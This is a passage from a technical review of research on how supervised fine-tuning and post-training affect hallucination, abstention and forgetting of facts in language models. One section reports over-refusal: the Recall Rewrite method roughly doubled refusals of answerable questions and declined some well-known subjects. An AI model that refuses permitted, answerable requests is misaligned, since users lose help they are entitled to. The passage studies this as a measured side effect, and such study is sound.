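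They then fine-tuned two models on MMLU. In both models' training data, the targets of the familiar examples were spread evenly across the four answer letters. The targets of the unfamiliar examples were also spread evenly for the first model, but for the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C. The second model's preference for B and C must have come from the fine-tuning data, because ignorance of the subject can't explain it.

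On TriviaQA, the researchers compared three sets of targets:

| Targets in the training data | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the right answer for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | No change in how often the model abstained |

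The last two models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets, but only one learned when to abstain. The "blind guess" hypothesis predicts this result, because it holds that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions default to the mix of targets it was trained on for unfamiliar examples.

The experiments are easy to interpret partly because they are narrow. Each model learned a single task, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. A general assistant trains on much more varied prompts, many of which it can partly answer.

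Fine-tuning targets are harder to write for long answers, because a model may know half of what belongs in a biography and the target would have to contain only that half. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Full fact-checking was too slow to use during training, so they estimated the scores with a separate reward model, which had gaps in its knowledge. The reward model greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects when it was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, but not when it was trained on Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly wrong about such subjects.

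| Share of facts that were true | SFT only | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | Reward model trained on Llama 2's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The last model gave at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog called Sam, while the last model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. But the two models' training differed in method as well as in its handling of unfamiliar material, so this comparison is weaker evidence about SFT targets than the trivia experiment.

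### Keeping targets within the model's knowledge

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already tried to correct the training targets. They had a base model answer every training question once. They kept the right answer as the target and added "I am sure" if the base model had got it right or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The model therefore still trained on unfamiliar facts, but they were labeled as unfamiliar.

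They measured the result by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam subjects from its training data, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 out of 100, compared with 51.9 after ordinary SFT. On other subjects it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4. But on one set of factual questions from outside its training domains, LLaMA-7B did worse than with ordinary SFT (74.6 versus 78.1).

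In a pilot study for *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced all the targets with model-written biographies and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of them. The base model wrote one set and got 39.1% of the facts right, while the same model with a search tool wrote the other and got 55.4% right. The model trained on the more accurate set was less accurate, getting 35.7% of its facts right, compared with 37.9% for the model trained on the base model's own biographies.

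This result suggests that more accurate targets don't always make a more accurate model, as Schulman would predict. However, changing the source of the targets changed accuracy by only about two percentage points, whereas 61% of the base model's factual claims were wrong before any SFT.

The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and about 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant. For prompts that called for facts, FLAME replaced the volunteers' answers with answers sampled from the base model. The researchers then counted the facts in each model's biographies:

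| Llama 2 70B | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with sample biographies in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT with FLAME | 19.9 | 19.5 |

SFT on human answers doubled the number of errors. It also added nearly six correct facts per biography, because the model wrote longer biographies. FLAME avoided more than half of the extra errors, with only about one fewer correct fact per biography than ordinary SFT. The FLAME model was also no less helpful on general instructions, where an automated judge preferred it to the ordinary SFT model 51.2% of the time.

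*PRISM* (2026) describes several newer methods. One, called NOVA, filters training data by how familiar it is to the model. Others replace the single required answer with a spread of probabilities.

### Five sets of targets compared

Results from different models and datasets are hard to compare, so Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one base model, Qwen3-4B, on several versions of the OpenAssistant targets. One version used FLAME. Another used UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, which removes claims from the human answers if the base model gives them a low probability. Evidence Rewrite takes answers from the base model and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall Rewrite, their main proposal, uses the repeated questioning described earlier to find claims the base model can't recall. It removes these from the human answers and substitutes a refusal if too little is left.

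The table gives the results for 500 biographies. The number of false claims is calculated from the number of true claims and their share of the total, excluding claims the fact-checker couldn't settle.

| Targets | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
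| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

FLAME's advantage disappeared here. One likely reason is that FLAME trains a model on its own answers, including the false ones, and a 4-billion-parameter model makes more errors than a 70-billion-parameter one. Evidence Rewrite, which checks the model's answers against Wikipedia before training on them, cut false claims by nearly half relative to ordinary SFT, but it also cut true claims by more than a quarter.

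Recall Rewrite removed the most false claims and also lost the most true ones. Its refusals were mostly well chosen. The ordinary SFT model had answered 248 of the 252 biography prompts that the Recall Rewrite model refused, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. One of those answers described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. When both models answered, the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false ones, compared with 14.7 and 15.6 for the ordinary model.

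The method did less well on WildHalu, a test covering 500 people, products and other subjects, many of them better known. The share of true claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the number of true claims fell by about a quarter. Eight of the 55 refusals concerned subjects that the ordinary model described mostly correctly. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were true.

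Recall Rewrite also increased unnecessary refusals on a test that mixes ordinary questions with questions about invented concepts. The share of unanswerable questions that the model refused rose from 43.9% to 66.3%, but the published figures imply that the share of answerable questions it refused also rose, from 12% to about 27%. The average score on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions fell only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

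Some of these refusals come from faults in the data-rewriting process, which developers could fix. Of the 302 refusals in the new targets, seven replaced answers in which the process had found no unknown claims. One of the seven replaced an answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza.

With a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, though it again reduced the number of true claims. More SFT data alone didn't help. Qwen3-4B got only 34.4% of its biographical claims right after SFT on Tülu 3, a much larger dataset.

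### How much the unfamiliar targets explain

The answer depends on what replaces the unfamiliar targets. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> only deletes material, and its model refused no more often than the ordinary model. It made about a third fewer false claims in biographies and almost exactly as many true ones. On this measure, unfamiliar targets account for about a third of the errors, perhaps somewhat more, because low probability is an imperfect sign that the model doesn't know a claim.

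Recall Rewrite also replaces some answers with refusals, and it eliminated about 78% of the false claims. Roughly three-quarters of that reduction came from prompts that the model now refused. The full 78% can't be attributed to unfamiliar targets, because much of it required teaching the model to refuse, which it could hardly have learned from the original data.

The two changes depend on each other. In the experiment described earlier, 302 refusals in training had almost no effect when the factual claims in the other targets were all unknown. When Becker and colleagues kept the Recall Rewrite answers but cut the number of refusals in training to 100, the model refused 66 of the 500 biography prompts, and only 43.9% of its claims were true. Training a model to refuse seems to require both examples of refusal and other examples that do not contradict them.

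Some of the remaining errors could come from unfamiliar claims that the filter missed. Becker and colleagues tested a stricter filter, which kept a claim only if the base model gave it consistently in reply to at least three of five questions. This removed nearly half of the factual claims in the training data. With 100 refusals in training, the share of true claims rose from 43.9% to 49.8%, so about half of the model's claims were still false. Most of those errors must have another source, unless even this filter let through a great many unfamiliar claims.

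The base model is an obvious possible source of hallucination. One training prompt quoted lyrics from the Beatles song "Dear Prudence" and asked for the title. Qwen3-4B's base model had not yet been fine-tuned to answer questions it could not answer correctly, but when asked five differently worded questions about the lyrics, twice each, it named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times.

### Recognizing a name

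A model can abstain on the right questions in the TriviaQA experiment only if it has some internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't. There is good evidence that pretraining provides one.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2, which Google released in both base and chat versions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They first asked the base model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

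Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The unknown-name feature responded to the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

The researchers had found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat model. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the 2-billion-parameter chat model and changed its internal activity in three ways:

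- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every question.
- Editing its parameters so that it could no longer produce that feature greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat model decline to answer even a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was also about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so these experiments are better evidence of what the feature can do than of how much it normally does.

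Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. To recall a fact, later parts of the network draw information from the name in the question. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was a known one. The feature therefore affects factual recall as well as refusal.

The most natural explanation is that pretraining creates a signal for whether a name is familiar, and fine-tuning connects that signal to refusal. To reduce hallucination, Google had fine-tuned Gemma 2 on data that included examples encouraging refusals, which would have taught the model that connection.

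*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. In its normal chat format, the model responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format itself switches on. When the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers.

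When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the features for unknown names didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

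The same mechanism may explain some confident mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and weakening them eventually made the model refuse. A model that has learned to refuse when a name is unfamiliar can still guess at facts it hasn't learned about a familiar one.

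Refusal also depends on the character a model is playing. According to a later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking a model to role-play as a child strengthened its "I don't know" feature on a question it could normally answer.

So Haiku declines by default unless it recognizes the subject of the question. This is the reverse of the habit that Schulman feared SFT would teach. The chat format triggers this default, so it almost certainly comes from post-training. But Haiku and Gemma 2 were both trained to admit ignorance, so neither can show what SFT does when nearly every target response gives an answer.

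### What base models do when they could abstain

Kang and colleagues show that SFT can control how a model guesses, but their scoring method suggests that SFT didn't create the guessing. They counted a TriviaQA question as unfamiliar when the base model had already given mostly wrong answers to it. *R-Tuning* also identified what a model didn't know by its wrong answers before SFT, as did Ferrando and colleagues.

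A defender of the imitation account can reply that the prompts caused those guesses, since Kang and colleagues took their sample questions from TriviaQA itself, where every question comes with an answer. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku without the chat format, so that it behaved like a base model, and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The model continued with "Pickleball", but hardly anyone would finish that sentence by admitting ignorance.

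Unanswerable questions make a better test because "I don't know" is a natural reply to them. Zhang and colleagues gave models such questions, including some about concepts that don't exist. Pretrained models and models given ordinary SFT rarely refused, but models trained on "I don't know" targets refused nearly every time. This suggests that ordinary SFT preserves the base model's existing tendency to answer.

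That test doesn't show whether a base model would abstain selectively if its prompt included a few "I don't know" answers to questions it couldn't answer. It might, because pretraining gives it a signal it could use. If it did, ordinary SFT might be suppressing an ability that a short prompt can bring out. If it instead abstained at the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions, post-training would have to teach it to connect the signal to refusal.

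SFT affects what a model guesses and how much it writes, as well as whether it guesses. It determined which letters Kang's model chose on questions it couldn't answer, and it made Llama 2 70B write longer biographies with twice as many errors. When asked about a stranger like Ruth Calloway, a base model probably detects that her name is unfamiliar but supplies a birthday anyway, because the writers it imitates would have known the date. SFT on answers from well-informed people does little to discourage this, and may lead the model to add her birthplace and education.

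## Fine-tuning and facts the model already knew

SFT can also make a model get facts wrong that it used to get right, as it did with Model B. Schulman's argument is about facts a model doesn't know, so it doesn't obviously predict these errors, but researchers have often treated them as evidence for it.

### Four degrees of knowing

To count lost facts, researchers first have to establish what the base model knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S the same questions many times. The questions, such as where a person was born or who founded a company, came from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the Wikidata database.

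Each prompt opened with four sample questions of the same kind and their answers, and the researchers used ten random sets of samples. For each set they recorded the model's top answer, which it gets by always choosing the most likely next token, and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. The resulting 170 answers placed each question in one of four categories:

| Category | Top answer over ten prompts | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
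|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

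The categories measure recall, so a fact that the model has stored but can't produce may count as Unknown. Strict scoring also causes some mistakes, since a check of 100 answers marked wrong found ten that were paraphrases or gave a place or term at a different level of detail. The Unknown label still seems fairly reliable, because no fine-tuned model in the per-category tests got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

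### Slow to learn, costly once learned

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown questions, which this report has so far called unfamiliar examples. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it already knew.

The model learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on held-out questions typically peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when the model could reproduce most of the familiar targets but few of the unfamiliar ones. The researchers continued training to 50 epochs, by which time it could reproduce them all. Accuracy on the held-out questions usually fell after the peak, and it fell further when more of the training set was unfamiliar.

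A set with more unfamiliar examples also has fewer familiar ones, which might explain the fall. The researchers checked by deleting the unfamiliar examples and training again. This made almost no difference for models stopped at the peak. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unfamiliar examples did better, and their lead grew with the share deleted. So unfamiliar examples did little harm until the model learned them.

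A linear regression describes the pattern quite well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of familiar and unfamiliar examples that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unfamiliar, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

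Training sets drawn from a single category show which facts the model lost:

| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy on all test questions, at the peak and after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, at the peak and after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

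After 50 epochs on Unknown examples, the model gave wrong answers about nearly half of the facts it had known best. Stopping early would have avoided almost all of that loss. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best results, largely because it taught the model to recall other facts it knew unreliably. Accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 69.9% at the peak, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown examples.

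These losses make up a small part of the total error. With the half-unfamiliar set, wrong answers rose from 57.0% at peak accuracy to 61.2% after 50 epochs, so overtraining accounts for about 7% of the final errors. Even with the wholly Unknown set, it accounts for only about 16%. A third of the test questions were Unknown before fine-tuning.

The damage also spread to seven kinds of question absent from the training set, although it was smaller there (up to 6 points, versus up to 14). For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model learns to answer without relying on its existing knowledge. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA-7B was most accurate after fine-tuning on known facts and least accurate after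 fine-tuning on unknown ones, and concludes that this verifies Schulman's claim. That conclusion seems premature, since a model that had only become worse at recall would produce the same scores.

### Obscure facts the model has seen

Fine-tuning can do harm even when every fact in it appeared in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, trained a small model on artificial facts, some repeated far more often than others, until it could complete them all. They then fine-tuned it on a new question format. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy on other facts than fine-tuning on the rarest ones. The gap shrank with longer pretraining, which suggests that the effect depends on how firmly the model has stored a fact.

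Their explanation starts from two ways of answering a question. Asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about the name, or it can take a shortcut and give a common occupation such as "actor". In a network with a single attention layer, the score for each answer is a weighted sum of what the name suggests and what the question suggests, and the weights are the attention that each receives. Ghosal and colleagues call the name's contribution to the right answer the fact's salience,

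$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(a)$ represent the subject and the answer, $r$ is the kind of question, and the matrix $W_V$ holds the stored facts.

Suppose Edda Morrow's name contributes 4 to "botanist", Carl Linnaeus's name contributes 10, and the question itself contributes 3 to "actor". If attention is split evenly between the name and the question, "botanist" beats "actor" for Morrow by 2.0 to 1.5. If attention to the name drops to 0.4, "actor" wins for Morrow by 1.8 to 1.6, while "botanist" still wins for Linnaeus by 4.0 to 1.8. The stored fact about Morrow is unchanged, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the answer.

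Fine-tuning shifts attention toward whichever part of the input better predicts the target. When the subject is obscure, that part is often the wording of the question rather than the subject's name. Questions of the same kind share that wording, so the shift affects all of them, including those about well-known subjects.

The researchers tested this on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using questions whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set covered popular subjects and the other obscure ones, with the same mix of answers. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. The latter also attended less to the subjects' names, as the theory predicts, and fell furthest behind on less popular subjects. The base model, prompted without examples, scored only 20.1%, so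 training on obscure facts still improved accuracy overall, but by less than training on popular ones.

Fine-tuning can also bias the answers. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a "Frequency Shock", in which a model too often answers with rare names that appeared in its fine-tuning set and too seldom with common names that were underrepresented there.

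In both the shortcut account and Schulman's, the model learns a bad way of answering. But in the shortcut account, the problem comes from training on facts the model has already stored, which would be safe under Schulman's.

### Forgetting without unfamiliar examples

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the PaLM experiment with open models, keeping only the two extreme categories. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the answers to the Unknown questions. When the researchers left out the Unknown questions, accuracy stayed stable.

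They also tried updating only part of the network:

| Parameters updated | Unfamiliar answers learned | Final accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unfamiliar examples | – | 95.8% |

The attention-only model trained on the same 8,000 unfamiliar targets but learned hardly any of them, and it forgot little. Forgetting therefore required the model to store the targets, not just train on them.

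Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, forgot slightly less and ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on less securely known facts. In the 1.5B model, it dropped from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions. But on WeaklyKnown questions, training only on HighlyKnown examples cut accuracy from around 16% to below 5%, while including unfamiliar examples left it at about 14%. Filtering the training data can therefore also reduce accuracy.

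Ordinary instruction data produced a milder result. The researchers trained the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then dropped to 79.5%, which is 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 below the base model. On a test of 229 questions, these drops equal about 17 and 6 questions. SFT itself had produced most of the accuracy the model later lost, and a net loss of six questions is weak evidence of lasting damage.

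### Imitation, capacity or interference

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, the question wording was the same, the answers were real countries, and the model learned every new fact.

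The labels mattered a great deal, contrary to what both imitation and limited capacity predict. With a million new facts, name-like places reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, whereas random identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the countries with invented names or codes made little difference.

The researchers also made intermediate labels by replacing one or two tokens in each invented name. They measured how closely the base model's internal representation of each type of label resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each type:

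| Label | Average similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence against a simple shortage of capacity. It also rules out a habit of ungrounded answering that spreads equally to every question. A defender of the imitation explanation could still argue that a habit spreads more to questions that resemble the training examples. "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like "Milan", so a model might learn to make up countries for codes without doing the same for cities. The habit's effect on questions about cities would then weaken gradually as the training labels looked less like names.

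However, that defense has to explain more than a readiness to answer, because a model that knows where Milan is can answer correctly. To get the answer wrong, it must also stop using what it knows, as in the shortcut account. Changes in the model's internal representations also support interference. The representations of the held-out places drifted by about 11% when the model learned name-like places but by about 5% when it learned identifiers, and a habit of answering doesn't explain that difference.

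### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the network as an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The memory adds up all the stored pairs, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score $s_y(x)$:

$$s_y(x) = \sum_i \langle u_y, u_{a_i}\rangle\,\langle k_{x_i}, k_x\rangle,$$

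where $a_i$ is the stored answer for subject $x_i$ and angle brackets denote the dot product of two vectors. Learning a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's prediction before the update. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which controls how much of the change reaches the old fact.

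Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" adds 2 to the score for Greece when someone asks about Bergadena. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, the same update adds 1.4 to the score for Greece for questions about Milan. If Italy was ahead by only 1, the model now answers that Milan is in Greece. If the new fact had instead been about an identifier whose key overlapped with Milan's by 0.1, the update would have added just 0.2, and the model would still answer Italy.

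Over many new facts these disturbances partly cancel. Whether the model forgets the answer for $x_h$ then depends roughly on the ratio

$$R_h = \frac{m_h\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle^2.$$

Here $m_h$ is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The model is more likely to forget when $R_h$ is low, which happens when there is more overlap or the lead is smaller. This fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, which presumably had smaller leads.

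However, the formula doesn't match the results when it uses the similarities in the table. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give $S_h$ a value of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't take it above 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, against 10.3 for the names. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts only orderings, but here it gets the ordering wrong. The measured similarities may well include something common to all inputs, in which case the overlap that matters would be much smaller for identifiers. So far, the account explains why resemblance matters better than it explains how resemblance combines with scale.

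### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Self-distillation greatly reduces the forgetting. The researchers train the model for one epoch on known facts, freeze a copy as the teacher, and continue training on known and unfamiliar facts together. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}},$$

where the second term penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

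With this penalty, the model still learned 93.4% of the unfamiliar answers, and accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak. Methods that restrict changes to the parameters preserved much less of that accuracy, and the best of them, LoRA, ended at 83.4%. The penalty worked just as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but it did not help when it covered 76 random ones. This makes sense if forgetting happens when a rival answer becomes more likely than the right one, because plausible rivals will usually be among the likely tokens.

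On Alpaca, the self-distilled model finished 3.1 points above its starting accuracy. Learning new facts through SFT therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting. The method doesn't settle the argument about imitation, though, because keeping a model close to its teacher's outputs would limit both interference and a new habit of answering.

### Facts that come back

Some of the lost facts may still be in the network. Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people for *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), giving each a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B extra pretraining on 2,000 of these people, 1,000 of whom they used for testing, and kept the remaining 1,000 unknown to the model. The fine-tuning set covered all four kinds of fact, and in each experiment they made one kind entirely new to the model.

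Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half compared with a model fine-tuned only on known people. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three kinds barely fell, probably because the training set still included known examples of them. In a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on the affected kind fell by 74%, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

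Early stopping might not have helped much. A single epoch cut accuracy on the affected kind of fact by about half, whereas PaLM 2-S kept nearly all of its HighlyKnown facts at its peak performance. The invented facts were probably less firmly established, since the model had learned them only in the extra pretraining.

Dang and colleagues then trained a model on unfamiliar facts and finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the examples. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together gave worse results. The late examples didn't contain the test answers, so the model can't have relearned the answers from them. It must have still stored many of the facts it seemed to have forgotten, and regained the ability to recall them.

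As in the work on obscure facts, the affected models paid less attention to people's names. Limiting changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage. Changing the feed-forward layers can also change what a model attends to, because those layers help build the word representations that attention depends on. The attention results may therefore be compatible with the freezing experiment, in which updating only the feed-forward layers caused full forgetting, and with the feed-forward damage that Zucchet and colleagues found.

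The damage also depended on the wording of the question. Training on reasoning tasks about unknown people reduced accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even rather than odd. It reduced accuracy by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Bad recall therefore spreads to similarly worded questions, which gives some support to the defense of imitation against the identifier test. Interference between names and the model learning to ignore names could both contribute to forgetting.

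### Lost facts and guesses

These results all concern facts that the model had some ability to recall. They are evidence against simple imitation as the cause of forgetting, but they don't show whether imitation makes a model guess about someone like Ruth Calloway, whose birthday it never learned. Gekhman and colleagues included Unknown test questions, but their main measure was accuracy, which gives a wrong guess and an abstention the same score.

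One of their smaller experiments did count abstentions. They took the half-unfamiliar training set and changed its unfamiliar targets to "I don't know". Their figures imply these shares of all test questions:

| Unfamiliar targets | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | To the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
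| "I don't know" | To the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Changing the targets reduced wrong answers by about 35 to 40 points, many times the 4.2 points that overtraining added, though it also removed some right answers. The models trained on correct answers never abstained, even at the peak, when they had learned few of the unfamiliar facts. But the prompts for the base model contained only answered questions, so the experiment can't show whether SFT taught the model to answer everything or left an existing tendency unchanged.

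## Error rates and confidence before and after post-training

Experiments on supervised fine-tuning alone omit the preference optimization and reinforcement learning that usually follow. Comparing a base model with its finished version covers every stage, but the prompts and answer lengths also tend to differ between the two. Post-training could add wrong answers, make a model more confident in wrong answers it would have given anyway, or both.

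### InstructGPT

The earliest comparison of this kind favors supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote the SFT targets and checked outputs on tasks such as summarization for information that was not in the supplied text.

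OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports hallucinated information in 41.4% of outputs from base GPT-3, 7.8% from the SFT model and 17.2% from InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, which leaves the order of the three models unchanged.

These figures are weak evidence for or against Schulman's argument, because a model can summarize a text faithfully without having stored any facts about its subject. Ouyang and colleagues also pooled the results for models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters because the samples were small. The pooled ranking may not hold at every size, and the results for each size appear only in a chart without printed values.

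The base model was also at a disadvantage. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 responded with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. The gap between 7.8% and 17.2% doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT didn't start from the SFT model in the comparison. That model had 16 epochs of SFT, while InstructGPT had only two, with some pretraining text mixed in, before reinforcement learning.

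The paper does print results by size for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and come with no supplied text. Each cell gives the share of answers that were true and, in brackets, the share that were both true and informative:

| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2% (19.3%) | 32.4% (26.7%) | 29.7% (28.5%) |
| 6 billion | 22.0% (18.6%) | 43.6% (25.3%) | 47.6% (46.4%) |
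| 175 billion | 28.4% (25.1%) | 51.5% (27.1%) | 71.2% (68.9%) |

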